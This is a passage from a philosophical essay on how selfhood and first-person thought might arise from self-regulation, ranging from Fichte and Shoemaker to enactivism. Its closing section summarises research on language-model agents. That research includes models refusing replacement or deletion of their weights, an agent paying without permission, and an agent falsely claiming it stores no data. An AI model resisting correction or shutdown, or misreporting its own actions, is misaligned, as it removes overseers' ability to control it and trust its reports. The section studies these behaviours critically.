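Martin (2025), in *Selfhood and autonomy from a dynamical perspective*, thinks that models of this kind leave out development. Many describe a system that moves around fixed settings, whereas human beings both preserve and develop their form. Drawing on Jean Piaget's theory of child development, Martin describes periods of balance, in which a person makes small adjustments, separated by crises that she can overcome only by reorganising herself. The woman's changes of method belong to a period of balance. A crisis might come if she discovered that her calm manner had let a colleague bully the new staff for a year.

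The four philosophers can all allow for this kind of flexibility. Bratman's policies resist reconsideration without ruling it out, since a planner who never changed her mind would carry out plans that no longer made sense. On Watson's account, a person can revise one value in light of others. Frankfurt sets firmer limits, because he thinks a rational person finds some choices unthinkable, such as destroying the world to avoid a scratched finger, and that someone who had to weigh up that choice would already have something wrong with them. So a person may be right not to reconsider a few values.

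Derek Parfit tests the difference with a story about a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who expects to become conservative when he is older and richer. The nobleman draws up a plan to give away the land he will own, and arranges that only his wife can cancel it. He asks her to promise never to cancel it, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as dead.

Chappell reports Korsgaard's response that if the wife can hold to the plan, the husband should be able to do so himself. He is treating his future opinions as facts to predict, like the weather, when he can assess them now. If he thinks the conservative arguments are good, he should reconsider the plan, and if he thinks they are bad, he should commit to rejecting them in the future. Only something like mental illness would justify handing the task to somebody else. This criticism of his attitude seems right, though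 it may underestimate how gradually money changes what people find convincing. A sensible person might both resolve to keep her values and take precautions in case she fails.

### Keeping, abandoning and losing a value

When the irritable woman decided in September that a little anger was sometimes justified, she still valued calmness but applied it differently. On each of these accounts, she governs herself throughout the change. Frankfurt can point to her continuing concern, Watson to the judgement behind the revision, Korsgaard to a principle the woman has made more precise, and Bratman to a policy that developed from her earlier one.

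Now suppose that in December she gives up the value. She has come to believe that the manager encourages calm to keep people from complaining about unpaid overtime, and that open anger would be more honest. Watson, Korsgaard, Bratman and Frankfurt can all accept that she still exists after this change. Watson would say she has rejected one value on the basis of others, such as fairness. Korsgaard would say she has chosen to become a different sort of colleague. Bratman would say one continuity in her life has ended, but her memory of the reasons and her plan to organise the staff still connect her to her past. Frankfurt would add that she could not have given up calmness if she had been unable to help caring about it.

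An injury could produce the same outward behaviour. Suppose a car accident damages the front of her brain, and afterwards she shouts at her colleagues and is puzzled that anybody minds. She didn't reject calmness for a reason or adopt a policy that led to the change, which happened to her as a spasm does. If she still cares about her children and can be ashamed of some of her impulses, she has lost one value but remains an agent on all four accounts. If she no longer has any attitude to her own desires, she has become what Frankfurt calls a wanton. If she has no values left, Watson would say she has lost her identity as an agent.

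A person can lose her identity as an agent without being replaced by someone else. These philosophers mainly explain what makes a person's actions and desires her own, and a theory of agency gives doctors no reason to think that a patient whose values have changed is a different person. Whatever had happened to her values, they would still be treating the woman who had the accident.

### How people judge identity

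To study how long people's values last, psychologists often survey the same adults for years and measure whether those who gave tradition or achievement a higher priority than others did at the start still do at the end. Over a few years, most people roughly keep their rank relative to others. Their values could still change, because everybody could come to care more about security while the ranking stayed the same. These surveys also don't distinguish a value that someone would defend on reflection from one that she absorbed in childhood and has never examined.

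In experiments published in 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants to imagine people whose minds had changed, for example through a brain injury. Participants thought that a change in moral character altered a person's identity more than a loss of memory or perception did. This is a problem for a simple memory-based version of Locke's theory, at least as a description of how people ordinarily think.

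In a survey published in 2015, relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases saw the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia, which often affects social and moral behaviour. They saw less in Alzheimer's disease, and least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Changes in moral traits predicted these judgements better than memory loss did. The relatives knew the patients well, which makes the survey more realistic than one about an imagined brain injury. But they also had to live with the changes, and a woman whose husband has become cruel may call him a stranger partly because she has lost the relationship they had.

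In a study by Kevin Tobia, people were more inclined to say that a man was no longer the same person when an injury had made him cruel than when it had made him kind. They may have been judging whether the man's true character, which they assumed to be good, was still there. If they had been judging only whether the same individual had survived, equally large changes for better or worse should have affected their answers equally.

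Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom criticise this research for confusing two senses of "the same person". The phrase can mean that someone is very similar to how he was, or that he is one and the same individual. A wife who says that her husband is not the man she married usually means that he has changed. She still signs hospital forms as his wife and does not believe that the man she married has died.

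## The objection that representing one's own states presupposes a represented self

When the irritable woman works on her temper or decides what she values, she relies on thoughts such as "I am getting angry". Proust, Frankfurt and Korsgaard describe people who can already think this way. An objection dating back to the 1790s is that self-regulation could never have produced this ability, because recognising a state as one's own already requires a representation of oneself.

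### The argument in steps

The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To regulate states as her own, a person must represent them as her own.
2. To represent a state as her own, she must represent its bearer, the one who has it, as herself.
3. To represent the bearer as herself, she must identify the bearer with herself.
4. To identify anyone with herself, she must already represent herself as herself.
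5. Therefore, she cannot first come to represent herself as herself by representing or regulating her own states.

Dews (2025), in *Commemorating Dieter Henrich*, illustrates the need for prior self-knowledge with a shop's security monitor. A shopper glances at the screen and realises she is looking at herself because she recognises her clothes, her hairstyle or a gesture she is making. These clues help only because she already knows they are hers. Similarly, if the irritable woman had to work out whose anger she had noticed, she would already need to know something about herself to compare with the angry person.

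The objection is about how anyone becomes able to make first-person discoveries, such as Perry's discovery that he was the shopper with the torn sack. *Naturalizing Self-Consciousness* (Sá Pereira, 2018) retells a similar story about the physicist Ernst Mach, who got on a bus, saw a man coming towards him and thought how shabby he looked, then realised that he was looking at his own reflection.

### From Fichte to Shoemaker

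The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte attacked the view that self-awareness arises when a thinking subject turns its attention on itself. Philosophers call this view the reflection theory, after Locke's word for the mind's observation of its own operations (Zahavi, 2007, *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*). Dieter Henrich revived Fichte's criticism in a 1966 essay, and the Heidelberg School is named after the seminars he held in that city.

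Dews separates two problems that Henrich found in the theory. The first is the shopper's problem of knowing which person is herself, and the second is what exists before reflection begins. If the thing that turns back on itself is already a self-aware subject, reflection did not make it one. If it is not, reflection will reveal only something that lacks self-awareness.

Fichte's theory went through three versions. In the first, "the I posits itself absolutely", meaning that it comes into being through its own spontaneous act. Ulrich Pothast, another member of the Heidelberg School, asked how anything could perform this act before it existed, much as critics ask how Korsgaard's agents could make themselves. Henrich objected that an activity can produce itself without being aware of itself, which seems fair, since bacteria do so. Fichte next wrote that the I "posits itself as positing itself".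 This adds the awareness but doesn't explain how it relates to the activity, so it may bring reflection back. Finally, he described the I as an activity with an eye implanted in it. This makes awareness part of the activity from the start, but Dews points out that it is a metaphor and not even the outline of a theory.

In 1968 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker reached a similar conclusion by examining the word "I". Suppose a girl looks at two height marks on a wall and says "I have grown six inches", but the marks are her brother's. She is right that somebody has grown six inches but wrong about who, which Shoemaker calls an error through misidentification. If she says "I have toothache", she may be wrong about the toothache, perhaps because her mouth is numb and she feels only the pressure of the dentist's instrument. But she cannot notice a toothache and be wrong only about whose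 it is. According to Shoemaker, this is because she never identified anyone as having it.

This immunity doesn't make people infallible about themselves (the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the two ideas separately), but it does suggest that some self-knowledge needs no identification. Shoemaker argued that there must be such knowledge, because a person can recognize herself in a mirror only if she already knows something about herself. Introspection doesn't avoid the problem. If the irritable woman tried to pick out her inner self as the one that only she can introspect, she would have to know that she was the one introspecting. Perry's supermarket case supports the same conclusion, since no description of the culprit would have stopped him unless he believed that it fitted him.

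Shoemaker's argument supports the objection's premise that people need prior self-knowledge to identify someone as themselves. But it also implies that some first-person thoughts involve no identification, which contradicts the objection's assumption that they all do.

### A circle and a regress

*Fichte's Original Insight Reviewed* (Sá Pereira, 2021) presents Fichte's problem as a dilemma. Suppose the irritable woman reflects on an angry person and knows that this person is herself because she knows that she is the one reflecting. If she learned that she is the one reflecting from a second act of reflection, she would need a third to learn who was performing the second, and so on in an infinite regress. If she knew it without further reflection, the explanation is circular, because she already had the self-knowledge that reflection was supposed to give her.

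Fichte also described a regress about consciousness. Suppose a person's anger is conscious only if she has another conscious state about it. That state would need a third conscious state about it, and the third would need a fourth. A theorist can stop this regress by allowing the last state to be unconscious. But the circle remains, because even an unconscious thought that the anger is hers has to represent her in the first person.

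This circularity is not a problem when an adult reflects on herself, because she can already think about herself and may learn by reflecting that she is angrier than she supposed. It is a problem only for a theory that has to explain where first-person thought comes from, as a theory of the emerging self does.

### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

David Rosenthal's theory of consciousness seems exposed to both problems. In his view, a person's mental state is conscious when she also has a suitable thought that she is in it. The irritable woman may be angry all morning without realising it. Her anger becomes conscious when she thinks that she is angry, provided she doesn't consciously infer this from her behaviour.

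Rosenthal stops the regress about consciousness by saying that a woman's higher-order thought that she is angry is usually unconscious. It becomes conscious only if she has a further thought about it, as when she deliberately introspects. Zahavi asks why an unconscious thought should make an otherwise unconscious state conscious. Rosenthal can answer that a conscious state is simply one that a person is aware of being in, so the thought can make her anger conscious without being conscious itself. Similarly, an actor can be famous because many people who are not famous know who he is. This answer is consistent, but it will satisfy only those who accept his definition of a conscious state.

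The circularity objection raises a different problem. Zahavi argues that it isn't enough for one of the woman's states to be about another. Her anger also has to appear to her as hers, and an unconscious thought that has no acquaintance with itself cannot recognise the anger as belonging to the same mind.

In later work, Rosenthal replied that a first-person thought requires no earlier recognition of oneself. When the woman thinks that she is angry, she is disposed to identify the person the thought is about as the one who is thinking it, but she need not do so unless somebody asks. If he is right, she can have a higher-order thought about herself without first identifying herself. But the theory then assumes that she can have first-person thoughts and doesn't explain how she acquired the ability. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Rosenthal's theory as an account of which states are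 conscious, but it does count against using the theory to explain how a creature first comes to think of itself.

If conscious experience requires such sophisticated thoughts, babies and animals may lack it. Zahavi reports that Peter Carruthers, in work from 1996 to 2000, held that only creatures with a theory of mind have conscious experiences. Carruthers accepted that there is nothing it is like for a young infant or a cat to be in pain. Most people find this hard to believe, and many philosophers take it as a reason to look for a simpler kind of self-awareness.

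### When there is only one candidate

The simplest reply is that a system can regulate its states without representing them as its own. Bacteria do this when they adjust their swimming, and on Proust's theory, people do it when they monitor a memory search. The irritable woman may slow her speech when her jaw tightens, without thinking about whose jaw it is.

This works as long as the controls are connected to only one candidate. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis imagine a team of search-and-rescue robots that all have direct access to one another's perceptions and beliefs. One robot believes a train is rushing towards it. Another believes it must keep still to avoid a tiger. If the robots pool these beliefs without recording whose they are, the first may stay on the track and the second may run from the tiger. Each robot therefore has to keep its own beliefs separate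 from the others'.

People are often in a similar position, although they have no direct access to other minds. The woman hears about her colleagues' bad moods, remembers their promises as well as her own, and receives complaints that may or may not be about her. She can ease her jaw without sorting out which of these concern her, but she cannot carry out a long project of becoming calmer without doing so. The reply therefore works for much of the self-regulation found in cells and animals, but for less of the kind Proust considers necessary for being a person.

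### Referring to oneself without identifying oneself

A system that has to mark some information as its own may not need to identify itself. Anderson and Perlis develop this idea with a robot called JP-B4, which is leaking oil. It has a rule that leaking robots need repair and a procedure for finding a robot, grabbing it and towing it to the repair shop. The word "I" alone doesn't help JP-B4 get repaired, because if it stores the sentence "I am leaking oil", it will look for a robot called "I" and report that it can't find one.

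Suppose an engineer changes the procedure so that whenever the name of the leaking robot is "JP-B4", the robot drives to the shop. The name now has the effect on the robot that the word "I" has on Perry. A satellite receiver can also store the robot's position directly under that name, so the robot doesn't have to survey the area and work out which object it is. The name refers to the robot because it is connected to the robot's sensors and wheels. Anderson and Perlis conclude that basic self-reference depends on stipulation, backed by the right structure, and not on identification.

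This is a strong reply to the claim that all self-reference requires identification, but it explains less about first-person thought, which isn't limited to one task. When Perry realises that he is making a mess, he can stop, feel embarrassed, apologise to the manager and remember the episode next week. Anderson and Perlis acknowledge that the robot's name would need connections to much more than the repair procedure, and they deliberately leave consciousness aside. Their example makes it plausible that first-person thought could develop from simpler self-reference by gaining more connections, but it doesn't explain how these would develop without an engineer.

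The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat thought the puzzle arises because philosophers imagine self-awareness as a subject looking at an object. In his view, a competent speaker needs no such inner look, because she knows the rule that "I" refers to whoever says it. Sá Pereira objects that she also has to know that she is the one saying it. Suppose the irritable woman hears an old recording of a voice saying "I was rude this morning" and doesn't recognise it as hers. She knows the rule for "I" and knows that the speaker was rude, but she doesn't know that she herself was.

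Sá Pereira's own proposal is that self-consciousness rests on identity, a relation that everything has to itself and that no inner self has to set up. Through learning, some brain states come to represent the whole cognitive system, and the system thereby represents itself as a subject. Identity determines whom these states are about, but it cannot be what makes a thought first-personal, because Mach was identical to the shabby man in the reflection and still didn't recognise him. Learning would have to make it first-personal, presumably by giving the brain states the kind of role that JP-B4's name has.

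### Awareness without representation

Zahavi accepts that nobody can recognise herself without already being acquainted with herself, but denies that this acquaintance is a representation. When the irritable woman has a headache, she feels it from the first-person point of view. Zahavi thinks this makes it hers from the start, so she doesn't have to examine the pain and then decide that it is hers. This pre-reflective self-awareness is a feature of the headache itself, not a second state directed at it, so neither the regress nor the circle arises.

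Part of the argument is that objects of experience always differ from the experience of them. The woman can walk around a chair and see that it is separate from her seeing it, but she cannot get outside her own experience in that way. Philosophers have much less to say about what this awareness is. Henrich thought it was almost impossible to describe directly, because anyone who attends to it turns it into an object. Philosophers therefore infer much of what they say about it from the fact that reflection is possible.

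Philosophers disagree about how much the most basic self-awareness contains. Manfred Frank thinks it is anonymous, so that awareness of pain includes no "I". If he is right, someone in pain still needs a way to get from that awareness to the thought that she is the one in pain. Zahavi believes the awareness already includes the fact that the pain is hers. This would give reflection what it needs, but the awareness would then contain much of what a theory of the self was supposed to explain.

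If this reply is right, a represented self does not have to come first, which helps theories of emergence. But self-awareness still has to come before the monitoring and correction of states, which is a problem for them. Reflection and regulation may change a person's idea of herself, but they cannot have created her most basic awareness of herself.

Barnden (2022), in *Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness*, agrees that people can reflect on their mental states only if they already have some simpler access to them, but doubts that the argument shows this access is conscious. If people can also have unconscious thoughts about their mental states, the same reasoning implies that these thoughts need prior access too, and there would be little point in assuming that this access is conscious. Unconscious access might then be enough for conscious reflection as well, by locating a person's states and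 presenting them to her.

Barnden proposes a physical form for this access, called meta-causation, in which one thing's causing another itself has an effect. If John makes Bill cry and this makes Mary angry, she may be angered by John's causing the tears and not just by the tears. On Barnden's theory, the causation that carries a conscious process from one state to the next also has effects within that process. This makes the process sensitive to itself without representing itself, so it has nothing to identify. Barnden then argues that any process with the right arrangement of meta-causation has pre-reflective self-consciousness after all.

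The proposal shows that prior access need not take the form of a thought. But it depends on a kind of causation that few philosophers discuss, and Barnden conjectures that such an arrangement is enough for consciousness. Even if the conjecture is true, a process's sensitivity to its own causation over a short time is far from a woman's knowledge that she made a resolution in March.

### Self-representation without concepts

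José Luis Bermúdez began with a related problem. To master the word "I", a child must be able to think of herself in the first person. But if philosophers can explain such thoughts only as the ones people express with "I", their explanation is circular. Bermúdez proposed that some first-person content needs neither language nor concepts. When a baby sees a toy as within reach, for example, her perception includes information about herself, because the toy is within her reach but not within reach of her mother across the room.

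Babies do use such information. It is less certain that it represents them to themselves, since Perry could reach for his beer without any mental word for himself. Anderson and Perlis object that removing concepts doesn't explain how any content comes to be about oneself as oneself. A man can see a bearded figure in a mirror in great detail and not realise that he is looking at himself. Making his representation nonconceptual wouldn't change this.

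The philosopher Kristina Musholt takes a middle position. She argues that perception and bodily sensation contain self-related information that guides action, but don't represent a self. A child begins to represent herself explicitly as she learns to distinguish her own perspective from other people's. This view fits Perry's beer example better than Bermúdez's proposal does. It also implies that nonconceptual information is only a starting point, and that explicit self-representation may require other people.

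### Proust's reply

Proust considered a form of the objection in 2003. When an agent commits herself to revising her attitudes, it may seem that her self makes the commitment and so must exist before any revision begins. Proust replies that this misunderstands what causes actions. When the irritable woman shuts her door, the causes are her wish to stay calm, her belief that fewer people will interrupt her, and the noise in the corridor. She is responsible for shutting the door, but she is not an extra cause behind these states. Before such states have a history of revision, Proust says, they belong to a mind that is not yet a self.

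She explains the self by appealing to a limited set of states that help cause a person's actions and also secure first-person reference. She doesn't identify it with all of a person's beliefs and desires, since these change too often, other people share most of them, and in principle somebody could copy them.

This is a good answer to Henrich's question about what exists before reflection. There is already a mind with desires, beliefs and working control loops, and it can change itself without a self to direct it. But the answer doesn't solve the shopper's problem, because Proust assumes that some of the mind's states secure first-person reference. To meet the objection, she would need to explain how they do so.

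Proust needs an explanation because she requires people who remember an action to know that they themselves performed it. She thinks using the word "I" is not enough, because young children and apes trained in language may, like a computer, use it without connecting one use to the next. She also says that a moment's awareness of perceiving or acting cannot give anyone access to a lasting self.

Suppose the irritable woman remembers in June that she resolved in March to be calmer. If the memory only has to influence what she does next, procedural reflexivity can supply the self-reference, because her brain has access to no one else's resolutions. But then her memory does little more than a monkey's experience with memory tests, which also changes its later choices, and Proust denies that monkeys are selves. If the woman must recognise that she made the resolution, that recognition meets Proust's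 standard but requires first-person thought. A mind would then need first-person thought before revision could make it a self.

Shoemaker's idea of reference without identification could narrow this gap. When the woman remembers making the resolution, she may use "I" for both the person who resolved and the person remembering, unless she has a reason to doubt it. She doesn't picture somebody resolving to be calmer and then work out who it was, so she needs no separate act of matching. If her sister told her that the resolution was the sister's, she could correct herself. This kind of recognition does require her to use the same "I" in thoughts about different times and to understand what would count as a mistake, and the wiring of a memory search gives her neither ability.

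### How a child might bridge the gap

Bogdan (2007), in *Inside loops*, suggests that children acquire the missing abilities in stages, and that better self-regulation is what moves them on. The stages differ in how a thought belongs to the child who has it:

| Kind of thought | Approximate age | How the thought belongs to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Me-thought | Before 3 or 4 | Her brain treats it as hers, though she did not deliberately start it. |
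| I-thought | After 3 or 4 | She starts it and registers that she did. |
| Self-thought | From 6 or 7 | She thinks explicitly about herself as the thinker, now or at another time. |

Bogdan thinks that at the first stage, the brain registers early thoughts as the child's in much the same way as it distinguishes movements of the eye from movements in the world. When a child moves her eyes, the image on each retina shifts, but the room doesn't seem to move, because her brain has predicted the shift from its own command. The brain makes this prediction without identifying the child.

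I-thoughts depend on inhibition, which improves as the front of the brain matures. An older child can imagine an action, such as fitting a bulky suitcase into the boot of a small car, without performing it. To do this well, she has to tell the imagined suitcase from the real one, keep in mind what the image is supposed to show, and correct it if she has made the suitcase too small. Bogdan believes that controlling her thoughts in this way makes her aware that they are about things. Even then, he says, her thoughts need not contain a separate representation of a self.

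Some of Bogdan's evidence comes from experiments in which people took about as long to imagine a movement as to make it, and used many of the same brain areas for both. These results support the idea that imagining an action grew out of the control of movement, but they don't show that controlling one's imagination makes one aware of one's thoughts. Bogdan admits that parts of the theory are speculative.

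Bogdan also argues that children understand other people's false beliefs at three or four but their own only a year or two later. If so, they could not acquire self-knowledge simply by applying to themselves what they know about others. But he notes that many psychologists doubt that this delay exists, and a large 2001 review by Henry Wellman and colleagues found that children did about equally well with both. Most children also recognise themselves in a mirror before they are two, so some ability to identify themselves seems to develop before Bogdan's I-thoughts.

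Language and other people probably contribute too. Proust says that words such as "I" and "you" help the mind develop into a self, and that a society may or may not encourage its members to take responsibility for their choices. Promises could help, for example. Suppose a three-year-old says "I'll put the bricks away" and wanders off. Her father later says "You said you'd put them away." To answer him properly, she has to connect the person who spoke with the person he is talking to now. Many exchanges like this could teach her to use "I" for herself at different times, and her father will correct her if she says her brother made the promise.

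She can begin by responding to "you" and to her name as the robot responds to "JP-B4", before she understands that they refer to her. Adults treat her responses as answers and hold her to them, and she gradually learns to do the same for herself. As with learning to read, there may be no first day on which she can do it. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on people who already think of themselves in the first person.

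Deaf children who gain access to a sign language late also tend to pass false-belief tests late, which suggests that conversation helps children understand minds. But those tests are mostly about other people's beliefs, so they provide only indirect evidence about first-person thought. The ages in Bogdan's account also cannot show which influence matters most, because inhibition, language and social understanding all develop quickly in the same years.

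### Which claims about emergence survive

The objection defeats the idea that a creature first comes to think of itself by observing its states and attributing them to itself. To attribute a state to itself, the creature would already have to be able to think of itself.

The objection does not affect claims about simpler selves. If theorists say only that regulation produces an organism with a boundary, or an agent that controls its own thinking, they do not need to explain first-person thought.

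Proust's theory of persons survives in a weaker form. Revision cannot be the whole source of first-person thought if it requires people to recognise their earlier decisions as their own, but the two could still develop together. A child who can barely connect yesterday's promise with today's tidying has a little of both, and practice at one may improve the other. But her self would then result partly from what other people do, not only from her regulation of her own states.

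The subject of experience is the hardest case. If Zahavi is right that self-awareness is part of every experience, regulation could produce this kind of self only by producing experience. Nobody has shown that any of the control loops described so far can do that.

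## Whether the self-regulating system must be alive

Theorists define a control loop by what its parts do for one another, so the heating system and the irritable woman can both have one. Because the definition doesn't include cells or metabolism, an engineer could in principle build any of the loops described so far from metal and silicon, including those that Proust considers necessary for being a person. Varela would have expected such a machine to lack something, since he thought simulations could not recreate a living thing. If he was right, and a self needs whatever the machine lacks, regulation can produce a self only in organisms.

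### Parts that wear out

*Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (Bich and Arnellos, 2012) defends a version of Varela's view in reply to Tom Froese and John Stewart, who had interpreted autopoiesis in terms of Ross Ashby's cybernetics. Ashby's homeostat was a machine that did nothing until something disturbed it. It then changed its state, but not its parts, until it was in balance again.

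A cell never rests in this way, because its components decay, turn into other components or break down to release energy even when nothing outside disturbs it. It therefore has to keep producing new ones. Bich and Arnellos conclude that autopoiesis requires material self-production and intrinsic instability. By this standard, a robot that repairs itself after a collision is not autopoietic, because it doesn't produce its own parts and needed repair only because of the collision.

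They allow components other than proteins and fats, "yet not any components", because the parts must be able to transform one another and decay as molecules do. Their argument therefore excludes machines with lasting parts but allows for artificial life.

Bich and Arnellos also distinguish two kinds of closure. A system has operational closure if the results of its operations stay within it. It has organisational closure if it also produces its own components. When neurons fire, they affect other neurons but don't produce them. Humberto Maturana, who developed the theory of autopoiesis with Varela, once borrowed an idea from Ashby, but Bich and Arnellos point out that he was describing the nervous system, not the whole organism.

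This point supports the opposing view more than they intend. The loops that monitor a memory search or revise a value run in the nervous system, the part of an animal that Maturana himself was willing to describe in Ashby's terms. Self-production keeps the neurons alive, but showing that it contributes anything else to a self requires a further argument.

### Having something to lose

Di Paolo used the idea of precariousness to supply that argument. In a precarious system, each process would run down without the network of processes it helps sustain. *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being* (Huffermann, 2025) explains how enactivists, who build on autopoiesis, get from precariousness to norms.

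A bacterium's own activity keeps it in existence, and it would normally fall apart if all its processes stopped. A thermostat, by contrast, can sit unused in a drawer for ten years and still be a thermostat. The argument is that a norm belongs to a system only if the system itself would lose something by failing to meet it, and that only a system that can cease to exist through its own inactivity has anything to lose. On this view, only such a system has norms of its own.

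Precariousness alone does not give a system norms, as Huffermann's example of a candle shows. A flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if someone puts a glass over it, but nobody thinks the flame has failed at anything. If the candle started trying to escape from the glass, Huffermann says, an onlooker could fairly shout "It's alive!" The candle would then also have adaptivity, meaning that it acts to stay within the limits of its viability. For enactive theorists, an organism has norms because it is both precarious and adaptive.

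Maturana and Varela had not drawn this conclusion from self-production. In their early work, they called purpose "only an artifice of their description", meaning that observers read it into living machines. The argument for norms therefore depends on what Di Paolo added.

The argument explains why nothing is at stake for a thermostat, but it has gaps. Some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no activity, and they don't seem to lose their norms while dormant. The argument also assumes that going out of existence is a loss for the organism, which is the disputed step in every attempt to derive norms from self-maintenance. A machine could be precarious too, if engineers built it from parts that decay and that it must keep replacing. Under the argument, such a machine would have norms of its own, whether or not biologists called it alive.

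### Values that do not keep anyone alive

Civility doesn't keep the irritable woman alive, the hunger striker may die for her cause, and a memory search can go wrong without harming anyone. Huffermann concedes that responsiveness to the conditions of viability most likely won't explain all the norms that apply to organisms' behavior, and that the enactive approach needs other concepts, such as mastery of patterns of perceiving and moving.

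An enactive theorist can make the weaker claim that a being needs something at stake before it can have any norms, even if many of its later norms have nothing to do with survival. Chess players have to be alive, for example, though the rules of chess don't come from metabolism. This position is reasonable, but it no longer follows from the argument about inactivity. It also needs the premise that a system without survival norms could never acquire any others, and the fact that every known holder of values is alive is only weak evidence for that.

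The enactive definition of agency also does not mention life. An agent must actively maintain itself as a distinct individual, have its own norms, and cause at least some of the changes in how it interacts with its surroundings. The spasms of someone with Parkinson's disease do not meet the second condition, because they have causes but cannot succeed or fail. Huffermann argues that other self-organising systems could meet all three conditions, and that enactive theorists already find agency in habits and social life as well as in cells.

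These cases show that an agent need not be the same thing as an organism, but they don't show that agents could exist without organisms, because habits and social life both require living bodies.

### Functional selves in language-model agents

In 2026, several researchers applied criteria like these to agents built on language models. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An agent combines a language model with instructions, stored memories and tools such as web search.

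In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) argue that such an agent could have a self made of four components: self-attribution, autobiographical memory, a self-model with beliefs, and goals by which it evaluates outcomes. A component counts only if changing it alters later planning or choices. If an agent describes itself as liking chocolate but doesn't choose chocolate when offered several foods, the description is only a report.

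Yoshizawa and Kanai propose tests but have not run them. In one, an experimenter edits an agent's memory to change who did something. For example, the entry "I promised Dana the report by Friday" could be edited so that another agent made the promise. If self-attribution affects behavior, the agent should then treat the report as less of an obligation. Another test checks whether an agent keeps an old commitment to its own disadvantage, without a current instruction to do so. Yoshizawa and Kanai expect many existing agents with memory to pass the basic versions.

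On Yoshizawa and Kanai's account, two systems have the same functional self to the degree that their memories, beliefs and goals match and play the same roles, regardless of how the systems acquired them. Ruth and Nora would therefore share one functional self when they woke, and would gradually develop different ones. This avoids a contradiction because Yoshizawa and Kanai do not claim that copies are a single individual. But they also accept that an agent's functional self can include memories of a fictional past that somebody wrote for it.

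Their theory therefore gives little support to the claim that a self emerges from regulation. Proust holds that a self develops through revisions that actually take place, whereas in their theory a developer could install a finished self before it had regulated anything. They also assume that an agent can hold first-person attitudes such as "I did this". Their tests might detect such attitudes, but they don't explain how a system comes to have them.

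Yoshizawa and Kanai allow that some forms of selfhood may require a body. They hypothesize only that an autobiographical self could continue through a change of body or underlying model. They add that a self need not resist being shut down, and so reject the idea that its continued existence must matter to it.

### Stakes that a system cannot ignore

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, takes a position between these two. Zare argues that a system can have a character, with values that persist, only if it regulates something its own functioning depends on, its past changes how it evaluates things now, and it has a self-model that connects its history to its commitments. None of these conditions requires the system to be alive.

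The first condition distinguishes a low battery from a sentence about a low battery. An empty battery stops a robot, but a language model can ignore the sentence, or a later sentence can contradict it. For Zare, text would meet the condition if it limited what a system could do as firmly as an empty battery does.

Zare cites a 2024 study by Kovač and colleagues as evidence that current models lack persistent values. The study found that the values language models express become less stable as a conversation gets longer. This fits the theory but doesn't show which of the three conditions is missing. Human values also shift with circumstances, and a better memory might be enough to steady a model's values without giving it any stakes.

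Zare suggests a test that needs no robot. One agent would work under a real limit, such as a fixed number of tool uses, while another would only read that it had such a limit. If real stakes matter, the first agent should reorganise its plans as it runs low, in a way that the second does not. Zare has not run this test, and says that the necessity of the three conditions is "argued rather than demonstrated".

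Even a positive result would leave doubt about whether having a limit is the same as having something at stake. A phone that dims its screen when its battery runs low is monitoring and responding to something it cannot do without. Yet few people would say that the phone has anything to lose, and someone can recharge it the next day, whereas a dead bacterium cannot be restarted. The enactive argument is stronger than Zare's on this point, though it also requires much more.

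### Stating an identity without acting on it

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, explain how an agent could describe its values correctly whenever asked and still not act on them. The model at the centre of an agent keeps no memory of its own between steps. It responds only to the input the agent gives it, so a stored commitment can't influence a step unless the agent retrieves it for that step.

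Suppose a travel agent of this kind has the task of booking cheap flights and a rule never to pay without asking. At one step the model's input includes the rule but not the task, and at the next it includes the task but not the rule. If a customer asks about either, the agent answers correctly. But when it makes the booking, the rule is missing from the input, so it pays without asking.

Perrier and Bennett express this in modal logic. If ◇*p* means that *p* is true at some step within a stretch of time, then

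◇(*p* ∧ *q*) implies ◇*p* ∧ ◇*q*, but not the other way round.

The task and the rule can each be active at some step without ever being active together, so persistence can be measured in two ways. Weak persistence is the share of stretches in which every part of the identity is active at least once, and strong persistence is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step. If the task and the rule alternate, weak persistence is 100% and strong persistence is 0%.

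An agent's report of how it works can also be false. In another of their examples, an agent says it never stores personal data while its memory system is saving the whole conversation to disk.

Perrier and Bennett prove that such failures are possible, but they don't show that the failures are common, and they report no measurements. Their model of an agent also leaves out whatever the language model itself learned in training. People rarely have all their commitments in mind at once, and the woman's habit of waiting before she answers can work without her thinking of it. A trained disposition could work the same way in an agent. Still, their argument is a good reason not to treat fluent self-description as evidence of self-regulation.

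### Five meanings of "I"

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained self-descriptions into five language models. They taught each version of a model to use "I" for one of five things: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the process now running, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, or the model's preferences. Pairing each model with each meaning of "I" produced 25 versions.

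For each meaning, the training consisted of 1,200 short exchanges about what "I" refers to, what counts as the same "I", and when it ends. Hao and Ho excluded any exchange that expressed a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim to be conscious. They then gave the models hypothetical decisions, such as whether to let an operator replace their weights and delete every copy of the old ones. They usually collected 64 answers to each question from each version, and another language model classified the answers.

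The table gives the average share of answers in which models refused a change that would end the thing in the first column:

| What would end | Untrained models | Models trained to identify with it | Models trained to identify with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

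Hao and Ho report that training raised these refusals by between 8 and 52 percentage points over the untrained models. The model-by-model results behind these averages don't support this for goals or preferences. The reported increases are much closer to the differences between the last two columns. Comparing those columns is useful in itself, because both groups went through the same kind of training and one of the untrained models often declined to answer at all.

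The effect was also less selective than Hao and Ho suggest. Models that identified with their running process refused a change of goal in 85% of answers, more often than models that identified with their goal.

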